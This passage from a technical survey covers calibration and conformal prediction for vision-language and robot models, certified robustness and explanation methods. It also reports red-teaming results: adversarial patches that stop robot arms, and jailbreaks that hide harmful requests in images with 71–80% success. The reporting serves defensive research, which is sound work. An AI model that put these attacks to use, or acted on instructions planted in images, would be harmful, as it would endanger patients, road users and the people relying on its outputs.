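2. For each scan, calculate the score $s_i=1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
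3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate. This score is the calibration quantile, $\hat q$.
4. For a new scan, list every diagnosis $y$ with $1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le\hat q$.

With 99 scans and $\alpha=0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new scan contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. The procedure guarantees that

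$$P(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}}))\ge1-\alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for scan $x$. The reason is simple. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be accurate or well calibrated. A bad model pays for the guarantee with large sets, though, and a list of every possible diagnosis is useless to a doctor.

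The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scans and the new scan is equally probable. This does not hold when the new scan comes from a different scanner, or when the calibration set is video frames from a few drives and the next frame comes from a different street.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose a rare group makes up a tenth of cases and the set contains the right diagnosis for only 50% of them. If coverage for everyone else is 94.4%, the total is still

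$$0.1\times50\%+0.9\times94.4\%\approx90\%$$

A hospital can protect a known group by calculating a separate $\hat q$ for it, but this takes at least $1/\alpha-1$ labelled cases from that group. With fewer, the procedure has to list every diagnosis. The minimum is nine cases for 90% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million, so conformal prediction still needs many labelled cases to prove that failures are rare. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration scans, the true coverage of one hospital's threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

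### Confidence in robot models

Conformal prediction is also used in robotics. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) cites KnowNo, in which a language model plans the robot's steps and asks a person for help when the instruction is ambiguous. The paper's own experiments test a simpler confidence measure, the average probability of the action tokens the model chooses. This can be computed for many VLAs because they choose each movement from a list of discrete tokens.

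They measured this confidence value before the robot first moved, for 22 combinations of model and LIBERO task group with 500 attempts each. UniVLA completed 97.2% of attempts in one task group, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.162. OpenVLA completed 88.0% in another, with an ECE of 0.060. A model that succeeds 97.2% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2.8 points on average, so most of UniVLA's calibration error must be underconfidence. A monitor that used UniVLA's confidence value would mainly cause needless stops.

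Calibration usually improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel explain the late decline by distinguishing confidence in the next movement from confidence in the task. After a robot has knocked over a bottle, it may assign a high probability to its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. They also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which lowered OpenVLA's ECE on one task group from 0.088 to 0.053 but barely changed UniVLA's (0.162 to 0.157).

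OpenVLA did worst on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, where its ECE was 0.381. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether the model's action probabilities could identify failures on these tasks and found an AUROC of 0.4485, no better than chance. Godwin then added a small set of weights to the model and trained only those, so that it gave higher confidence to successful attempts than to failed ones at a similar stage. Measured the same way, AUROC rose to 0.7327, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. That drop may be noise, since there were only three training runs, which succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of 100 test cases.

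A less invasive option is to train a small separate predictor on the robot model's internal features, without changing the model itself. Godwin's best predictor of this kind reached 0.6436, and the data are not enough to show that adjusting the robot model was better. A separate predictor also can't make the robot's movements worse, which is an advantage in safety-critical use.

Huang and colleagues' method also uses internal features, because $\pi_{0.5}$ generates continuous movements and has no action-token probabilities. The method learns how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage, then applies Platt scaling. In simulation, briefly handing control to an expert controller in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Doing so in a random 9% of attempts raised it to 89.7%. Huang and colleagues chose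 the attempts for handover after recording each one in full, so the result shows that the confidence ranking is useful but not how well it would work live. Handing over more often didn't always increase the success rate, which was 92.0% when 30% of attempts were handed over.

Their results on a real robot are weaker than they suggest. They report Brier scores of 0.0527 for placing a cup (48 successes in 50 attempts), 0.1545 for putting a toy duck in a cooker (43 in 53) and 0.2713 for folding a towel (24 in 48). Always predicting each task's success rate would have scored 0.0384, 0.1531 and 0.2500, which is lower, and therefore better, on every task. This comparison is unfair to the method because the success rates were not available in advance, but the reported scores give no evidence that it could tell which real attempts would fail.

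### Whether more accurate models are better calibrated

Researchers have already changed their view once on how accuracy relates to calibration. In 2017, Guo and colleagues argued that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, which suggested that accuracy had improved at the expense of calibration. As Zollo and Zemel recount, Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that more accurate networks were generally better calibrated and easier to correct. That debate was mostly about image classifiers, whereas current VLMs are also trained to follow instructions.

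Byun and colleagues' eight VLMs all had such training, and their accuracy did not predict their calibration. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 56.2% to 65.1%, but its average confidence also rose, from 86.0% to 95.4%, so it stayed about 30 points overconfident. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between accuracy and good calibration is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. These are open models of moderate size, and the largest commercial models may differ.

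How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, known as discrimination, depends on how the confidence is obtained. In Han and colleagues' ultrasound cases, four models ranked in the same order on discrimination as on accuracy when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers. When stated confidence was used instead, the most accurate model ranked last. Four models can't establish a trend, but these results show that a claim such as "better models know their limits better" needs to specify how confidence was obtained.

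*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison using MMDG-Bench, a benchmark of training methods meant to help models with several types of input cope with new conditions. For the confidence test, models learned to recognise seven actions from video and sound. The performers were humans, animals or cartoon characters, and the models were trained on clips of two of these groups and tested on clips of the third.

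One method, CMRF, was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (69.35% against 68.93%) but came last of nine on all three measures of confidence. Its average error rate along the risk-coverage curve was 17.1%, compared with 14.0% for ordinary training. At a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, CMRF also kept 77% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% for ordinary training and 67% for the best method. CMRF nevertheless came second at detecting clips from an unrelated dataset, so a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still be poor at detecting its own errors.

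Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't guarantee trustworthy confidence, and in their results the link between the two depends on the measure used. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and a good risk-coverage result is 0.78. But that measure partly reflects accuracy itself, since a model with fewer errors has a lower risk-coverage curve even if it declines cases at random. With AUROC, which measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, the correlation is only 0.27. The models tested processed video and sound with convolutional networks, an older design, so these correlations can't be assumed to hold for multimodal Transformers.

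Developers shouldn't infer from a model's high accuracy that its confidence estimates are reliable. Poor calibration is the smaller problem, because developers can usually correct much of it with a few hundred labelled cases from the place of use. Poor discrimination requires new information or new training to fix, and how well the model discriminates determines whether letting it decline cases reduces harm.

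### What a planner loses without confidence values

In a car, the model's probabilities are usually used by another program. A perception model such as BEVFormer locates objects, and a planner decides how to drive around them. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The planner should then brake whenever the probability that someone is in the way exceeds 0.1%. If the perception model passes on only the objects it classifies as present, it may leave out a possible pedestrian with a 20% probability, which is 200 times the braking threshold.

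BEVFormer's box scores could supply this probability, but only if boxes scored at 20% contain a real object about 20% of the time in the conditions where the car will drive. The model also scores only the objects it proposes, so if it proposes no box for a pedestrian, the car has no score to act on.

Uncertainty about where an object is matters as much as uncertainty about whether it is there. If the model places a pedestrian one metre outside the car's path, and its position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the chance that the person is in the path is about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is one metre, the chance is 16%. A bounding box without an error estimate looks the same in both cases, so the planner must either slow down for every pedestrian near the road or accept a risk it can't calculate.

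## Deliberate attacks and mathematical guarantees against them

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence is reliable only on ordinary inputs. An attacker can search for an input on which the model is both wrong and confident. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, and a model can score well on an ordinary test even if such an example exists for almost every test item.

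### Worst cases and averages

For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions that the attacker may produce, such as every picture in which no colour value differs from the original by more than one grey level out of 255. Robust accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every member of the set:

$$A_{\text{rob}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

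Benchmark accuracy is the special case in which $S(x)$ contains only the original picture. When $S(x)$ also includes altered pictures, an item counts as a failure if the model gets even one in a billion of them wrong, because an attacker needs only one such picture to succeed.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output because they add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, with weights of equal size. If noise randomly moves each value up or down by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel. An attack that moves each value by that amount in whichever direction lowers the score has about 388 times the typical effect of the noise ($\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388$). Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way. A model that copes well with natural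 corruption such as fog or blur may therefore still be easy to attack.

Nobody can try every picture in $S(x)$, so researchers look for upper and lower limits on robust accuracy. Testing a model against known attacks gives an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where those failed. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit, since a model may resist an attack even when nobody can prove it.

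### What several kinds of input add

An attacker can alter the image file directly or, without access to it, put something in front of the camera, such as a patch (a printed pattern designed to mislead the model). A patch greatly changes a small part of the image, so a defence against slight changes across the whole image may not stop it.

Attackers can also put text in an image, because VLMs learn to read such text and may act on it. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 VLMs on MultiTrust-X, a benchmark of 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. When the harmful content of a request appeared only in the image, attacks succeeded 71% of the time against InternLM-XC2 and 80% against LLaVA-1.5. The tests used requests that a model should refuse, but a robot that reads labels and signs could have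 the same weakness.

Inputs can also interfere with one another. MiniGPT-4-L2 always refused to repeat private details from earlier in a conversation when it received only text. It refused 67% of the time when an irrelevant picture was attached and 24% of the time when the picture was relevant. Misleading text can cause failures even when the camera image is intact, as it did when AVA-VLA received instructions with an irrelevant clause.

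*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the image or only the text often had little effect, while coordinated changes to both succeeded much more often. A filter that inspects each input separately can miss coordinated changes.

Many VLMs share a vision encoder because developers often take a public one, such as CLIP, freeze its weights and train only the parts that come after it. An attacker can study the public encoder and design an image that misleads it. That image may also mislead a product that uses the encoder, even if the product's other parts are secret.

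Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat were much more robust to altered images than most open models, and both use larger, specialised encoders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks designed on other encoders transferred less well to these two models. If so, the models scored well partly because the attack was designed on different encoders, and an attack designed for their own might do more damage.

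### Measured attacks on VLMs and robots

In Zhang and colleagues' image-captioning tests, altered images reduced some models' accuracy from above 90% to below 20%. Attacks designed to produce a particular false description succeeded more than half the time against several models, including the commercial model Qwen-VL-Plus. The newest models tested date from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

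Patches have a similar effect on robot models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured this effect mainly in simulation, and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) ran 50 trials per condition on a real robot arm. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Study | Attacker's access to the model | No patch | Patch |
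|---|---|---:|---:|
| *When Robots Obey the Patch*, simulation | Full | 98.25 | 5.75 |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenVLA on LIBERO | Full | 76.5 | 0 |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, same tasks, physical patch setting | None to its internals | 76.5 | 20.7 |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, bottle into pot | Partial | 72 | 12 |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, toy between bowls | Partial | 58 | 8 |

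The adversarial patterns cause most of the damage. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an ordinary patch without such a pattern lowered OpenVLA's success only to 60.5%. The strongest results assume that the attacker has a copy of the model, but researchers are working to relax that assumption. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches without knowing the robot model's architecture and developed a defence that reduced the harm. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents a single patch intended to work on many tasks and on models other than the one used to design it.

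These figures measure failed tasks, and most failed tasks don't injure anyone. In one demonstration, a real robot arm stopped whenever the printed patch was in view and resumed when someone removed it. Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot arm can do near people, but a car that stopped on a motorway could cause a crash.

### Whether anyone would do this in a hospital or on a road

An outsider would have to get into the hospital's network or image archive to alter a scan's pixels. With that access, swapping the scan for another patient's would usually be easier and would also fool a radiologist. A more plausible attacker is someone who already handles the images and profits from a particular result, such as a clinic whose payment depends on the diagnosis. Ordinary security covers much of this risk. If the scanner digitally signs each file, software can detect any later change without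 examining the model.

A road is easier to reach, since anyone can stick a printed pattern on a sign. But the pattern would have to work from changing distances and angles, and in many vehicles also despite lidar, maps and stored data from earlier frames. The robot arms in these studies did tabletop tasks, so their failure rates can't be applied to traffic. Someone who wants to cause a crash could also cover a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too.

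The threat still deserves attention on the road because cars of one type run the same software. A pattern that misleads one will probably mislead the others, whereas worn brakes fail in different cars at different times. A good driving record is also weak evidence of safety against such attacks. Waymo's record comes from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone found a pattern that misled its cars.

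### Adversarial training and robust encoders

The main practical defence is adversarial training, which teaches the model on altered inputs. At each step, the training program searches for the altered version of an example that the model handles worst, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$ on that version:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

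The inner search multiplies the computation needed for training. The protection also depends on the chosen set $S(x)$, so training against faint changes to the whole image may give little protection against a patch.

Retraining an entire VLM this way would take a lot of computation, so some researchers retrain only the vision encoder. FARECLIP and SimCLIP are versions of CLIP trained without labels to give an altered picture nearly the same vector as the original. A developer can then replace the ordinary encoder with one of them, as Zhang and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

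| MultiTrust-X score | Original encoder | FARECLIP | SimCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 28.45 | 75.00 | 76.42 |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | 74.12 | 63.92 | 64.54 |
| Truthfulness, ordinary tasks | 54.06 | 45.56 | 45.29 |
| Truthfulness, misleading inputs | 48.41 | 35.29 | 36.61 |
| Average of all ten categories | 48.45 | 50.24 | 50.06 |

The robust encoders worked very well against the tested attacks but made the model worse at almost everything else that matters for safety-critical use. Zhang and colleagues explain that these encoders pass less visual detail to the language model. Part of the gain in robustness may come from the attacks being better suited to the original encoder than to its replacements.

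Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on where the model will run. A hospital with a secure network may never face such an attack, but it will certainly encounter unfamiliar inputs, on which the protection would lower the model's score by about ten points. A delivery robot that anyone can approach has more reason to accept the loss.

Combining defences can raise the overall score. When Zhang and colleagues paired FARECLIP with safety training on examples that include written reasoning, LLaVA's average rose from 48.45 to 69.66. But training on an existing safety dataset, VLGuard, had already raised the average to 67.40 with the original encoder. Most of that gain came from better refusals of harmful, biased or privacy-invading requests, which have little bearing on whether a model can find a fracture.

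### Guarantees from added noise

A model that withstands the attacks it is tested on may still fail against a stronger one. Certified robustness rules this out for a defined set of alterations, either with a proof that none of them changes the model's output or with a bound that holds with a stated probability.

Randomized smoothing provides such a bound for a network of any design. The user makes thousands of copies of the input, adds random noise to each one, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If the most common answer has probability $p$ under this noise, it will stay the most common answer for every change of length less than

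$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, written $\ell_2$.

The proof considers the worst-case model consistent with the observed $p$. Altering the picture shifts all its noisy copies equally, and the model most sensitive to that shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to it. For such a model, a change of length $\delta$ lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma)$. This probability falls to one half, where the majority is lost, when $\delta=R$. For every other model with the same $p$, the probability after the same change is at least as high.

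With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is 1.16. A change of length 0.5 could then lower the majority from 99% to 91% at worst. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 colour values, a change of length 1.16 alters each value by only $1.16/388=0.0030$, or about 0.76 of one grey level out of 255. This protection requires the model to classify pictures with noise of about 128 grey levels, so users often run a denoising program first.

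The attacker may also concentrate the change in one place, but a length of 1.16 allows little change there either. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which has length $\sqrt3=1.73$ and is already outside the guarantee. Changing each value by 0.5 in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels has length 43. The certificate therefore covers faint changes to a file but not the printed patches that stopped the robot arms.

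A larger radius requires either more noise, which makes the picture harder to read, or a higher $p$, which takes more copies to establish. After 10,000 copies with the same answer, the user can be 99% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99954, which limits the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ to about 1.66. Certifying 2.33, twice the original radius, would take about 2.8 million copies, all with the same answer. Ruling out rare failures by testing requires many trials for the same statistical reason.

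Delattre and colleagues measured about 156 seconds per image for 10,000 copies on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. A hospital could wait that long for a non-urgent scan, but a car that processes ten frames a second couldn't.

The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, so a certified answer can still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every scan normal would receive a certificate for every scan. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items on which the model is both correct and certified. This is a lower limit on robust accuracy for the test set, and extending it to new patients requires the same sampling assumptions as any other test score.

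### Guarantees from tracking bounds

Bound propagation analyses the network's arithmetic and uses no random sampling. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, starts with a range for each input value, such as the original plus or minus one grey level. It then calculates a range that must contain each value in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest score in the correct answer's range is above the highest score in every other answer's range, no change within the input ranges can alter the result.

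The ranges are safe but often much too wide, because a verifier that stores only ranges does not track how values depend on one another. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x-x$ is always zero, but a verifier that treats the two terms as independent would give the result a range from −2 to 2. Better methods, such as CROWN, bound each value with linear functions of earlier ones, which preserves some of these relationships.

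Attention makes the problem worse in two places. The first is the dot product of queries and keys, which multiplies two uncertain numbers, $q$ and $k$. The graph of $qk$ is saddle-shaped, and the verifier has to bound it from above with a plane. If both numbers lie between −1 and 1, one standard upper plane is $q-k+1$. At $q=1$ and $k=-1$ it gives 3, although the true product is −1. The plane $-q+k+1$ is exact at that point but equally loose at the opposite corner, where $q=-1$ and $k=1$.

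Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two planes and search for the best mixture at each product. On six-layer text classifiers, they could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. Each task allowed changes to only one word, and tasks with six-layer models took 11 to 16 minutes on average, compared with about ten seconds for the earlier method. They describe Transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

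Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, causes the second difficulty because each weight depends on every score. Suppose two image patches each have a score between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses only these ranges can only place the first patch's weight between 12% and 88%. But if both scores depend on the same pixels in the same way, so that they are always equal, the true weight is always 50%. The verifier then carries the unnecessarily wide range into the next layer, where it grows again.

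In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a fast way to calculate the exact worst case when each score can vary independently within its own range. They also proved that no method using only those ranges can give a tighter bound. They tested their method on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that only distinguished 0 from 1, it certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. Further progress will have to come from tracking how the scores depend on one another, which takes more time.

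The models in this research are very small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two vision Transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, cut into 4 or 16 patches, and classify about 60% correctly when there is no attack. The verifiers had 100 seconds to prove that changing pixels by one grey level couldn't alter an answer. The smallest VLM in Byun and colleagues' calibration tests has 2 billion parameters, about 26,000 times as many as the larger of these Transformers. The competition also included a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that network allowed only a single pixel to change.

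Apart from the size of the networks, verification is difficult because someone has to write down the property to prove. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can state a requirement for a whole region of possible encounters and use a verifier to try to prove it. But nobody can mathematically define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so proofs about image models usually cover only small changes to particular pictures.

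The verifier is also software and may contain errors. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes test problems designed to expose false proofs. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's proofs assume exact arithmetic, but most of their reported results use ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. A safety case that uses a proof as evidence also needs evidence that the verifier works.

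### Certificates for images and text together

Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when an attacker changes both. Suppose smoothing gives the correct answer a 99% majority with $\sigma = 0.5$, so the image radius is 1.16, and a text certificate guarantees that no permitted rewording will overturn that majority. A rewording could still reduce the majority to 60%, which would shrink the image radius to $0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.6)=0.13$. An attacker who changes both inputs could then succeed while staying within each separate limit.

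Delattre and colleagues derived a certificate for the combined worst case. They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that classifies content as safe or unsafe, using 400 memes whose picture and text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. In the main test, the attacker could alter the image slightly and add tokens to the end of the text. On the 100 examples where at least one method could certify something, the average results were as follows:

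| Method | Image radius | Added text tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Combined | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the combined row allows for one added token. When the attacker could add three tokens and make an image change of length 0.5, certified accuracy was 36–38%. With five or more added tokens, there was almost no guarantee. Text changes anywhere in the prompt were harder to guarantee against, and the average number of certified tokens was 0.33, because changing one or two words can reverse a sentence's meaning.

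The radii are larger than 1.16 partly because the filter flags content as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000, rather than requiring a majority. With $\sigma=1$, this lower threshold adds 3.91 to the radius. It may suit a content filter if false alarms do little harm, but a car that braked whenever one noisy copy in 22,000 seemed to contain a pedestrian might brake almost constantly. The full calculation also took about 500 seconds per item, although a quicker version with weaker guarantees took 44 seconds.

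The certificates may well understate the model's real robustness. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 examples with changes up to and beyond the certified limits, and the filter withstood the attack each time. This was expected within the limits, but the evidence for robustness beyond them comes from only one attack.

Other multimodal certificates cover different sets of changes. According to Delattre and colleagues, MMCert runs the model on random subsets of each input and covers attacks that change a limited number of elements, such as pixels or words. A similar method certified none of the memes, probably because removing parts of the picture or text destroyed the combined meaning. COMMIT covers geometric changes such as rotation in systems that merge several sensors, which is closer to what a car needs.

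None of these methods certifies a complete VLM that writes free text, or a VLA through a whole task. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates are best suited to single perception components, and that certifying how a model merges inputs and generates text end to end remains difficult. For a robot, a guarantee about each frame would also have to account for how one altered movement changes every later image.

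### Whether capable models do better on other safety measures

If more capable models were also more robust, a benchmark score could partly replace these resource-intensive tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of relationship for language models. They argued that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which lets developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. A strong correlation would still be good news for a user who cares about the measured property, but the benchmark would add little information beyond the capability score.

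For VLMs, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general capability, measured by two standard multimodal benchmarks, and the overall MultiTrust-X score. Capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in that score ($0.69^2=0.48$). With 30 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.44 to 0.84, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models are variants of LLaVA. Some of the correlation arises because the overall score includes truthfulness tasks that also measure capability, through object recognition and reasoning about pictures.

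The overall score hides differences that matter more for safety-critical use. Truthfulness, avoidance of toxic output and awareness of privacy were correlated to some extent, but most other categories were only weakly related. GLM-4v-9B and Qwen2-VL-Chat have nearly the same overall score (63.90 and 63.28) and similar scores on ordinary truthfulness tasks (66.08 and 68.74) and out-of-distribution inputs (78.37 and 78.97). But on adversarial inputs, GLM-4v-9B scored 70.85 and Qwen2-VL-Chat scored 38.97.

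A buyer who compared only the models' capability would have no reason to expect that difference. GLM-4v-9B's higher score may not mean it is safe from attack, because the attacks may have been a poor match for its encoder. To find out, someone would have to test each model with attacks designed for it.

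## Whether explanations show how the model decided

Attacks and certificates show how a model's output responds to altered inputs, but they don't identify what led to a particular answer. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the output. A reader usually needs an experiment to distinguish it from one that only sounds plausible, like the structured report GPT-5 wrote about a missing chest X-ray.

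### What people need explanations for

Engineers use explanations to find faults before release. If a heat map for the skin-lesion model described earlier is brightest over the surgical ink, an engineer can paint out the ink and run the model again. Even an imperfect map can be useful, because the engineer can test what it suggests. A map with nothing suspicious on it is weak evidence that the model is sound, because the model may be relying on the wrong features within the right region.

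A radiologist deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs an explanation that is right about this patient and that looks different when the model is wrong. If right and wrong diagnoses come with equally convincing explanations, the explanations may only lead her to rely on the model too much.

After a crash, investigators want to know why the car took a particular action. If the car recorded its sensor data and the developer kept the exact weights and random seed, investigators can replay the drive with a cyclist removed from the camera images and see whether the car still brakes. A written explanation saved during the drive gives them only a possible cause until someone shows that the car's path depended on that explanation.

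### Attention maps, rollout and relevance propagation

Developers can display a Transformer's attention weights over an image as an attention map, but the map is hard to interpret in a deep network. By the tenth layer, the token for one image patch also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on it may reflect something elsewhere in the image.

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows this mixing through the layers. Let $A_l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). Each layer also adds a token's old vector to its new one. Rollout assumes that the two contribute equally and multiplies the layers together:

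$$C=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and row $i$ of $C$ estimates how much each input token contributed to token $i$ after the last layer. For example, in a network with two layers and two tokens, one for the answer and one for an image patch, the answer token might give 80% of its second-layer attention to the patch. Its row in $\hat A_2$ is then (0.6, 0.4). If the rows of $\hat A_1$ are (0.9, 0.1) for the answer and (0.2, 0.8) for the patch, the patch's share is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.8=0.38$, compared with 0.8 from the last layer's raw attention.

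Mondal and Jagtap report that rollout correlates better with model predictions than raw attention does. However, rollout leaves out the processing between attention layers, and it produces only one map per picture. If the picture contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is the same as the map for "dog".

Relevance propagation solves the second problem by starting from the score of a single class. It passes that score backwards, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to their contributions. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply the relevance $R_l$ of each attention weight by the gradient $\nabla A_l$, which measures how much the class score would change if that weight changed slightly. They drop negative results and average over the heads:

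$$\bar A_l=I+\text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^+\right]$$

The method then multiplies these matrices across the layers, as in rollout. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" differ, so their maps differ too. A later version also handles cross-attention.

### Testing a heat map

In the deletion test, researchers blank out patches in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the patches in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should change much faster than with a random order.

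In a deletion test, the model's confidence may fall only because an image with blanked-out squares differs from its training data. The test can also miss redundant evidence. If a scan shows tumours in two places, hiding one may not change the model's confidence, even though the model used both.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies both tests to a method that traces the written reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B back to image and text tokens. Compared with earlier methods, the method improved one insertion score by 9.9% for image tokens alone and by 18.4% for image and text tokens together. The matching deletion scores, where lower is better, fell by 7.7% and 29.6%. The method is therefore better than earlier ones at finding influential tokens, but these scores don't show that it finds all of them.

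Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned about tumours, so a map that hardly changes can't show what the original network had learned. Some popular methods failed because they mostly traced edges in the image. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight something that didn't cause the model's decision.

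### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights fail as explanations. For a given text, they searched for weights $\alpha'$ as different as possible from the model's own weights $\alpha$ that left the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'}\;D(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|f(x,\alpha')-f(x,\alpha)|\le\varepsilon$$

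Here $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. They often found such weights. For example, a model that classified a film review as negative while attending to "terrible" might produce the same result while attending to "the". The learned weights also agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so changing the attention for one input at a time and keeping the rest fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, allows combinations that training might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make predictions similar to the original model's with different attention. They then gave each set of attention weights to a simpler network that processed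 every word separately. The original weights helped this network more than those from the new models did, so they contained information about the task. On some datasets, a model with equal attention to every word did about as well as the original, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Jain and Wallace expect an explanation to rule out alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that one decision can have several valid explanations. A crash investigator needs something closer to the first standard, because they have to find out what would have changed the outcome. An engineer looking for suspicious patterns can work with the second. The experiments in both papers mainly used recurrent text networks with a single attention layer. Raw attention is harder to defend as a cause in a deep Transformer, because its layers mix information from different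 tokens.

### Written reasoning about images

A VLM can also explain its answer in writing, which most users will find easier to follow than a heat map. To test whether the explanation shows how the model decided, researchers either edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match, or edit the image and check whether the explanation mentions the part that affected the answer.

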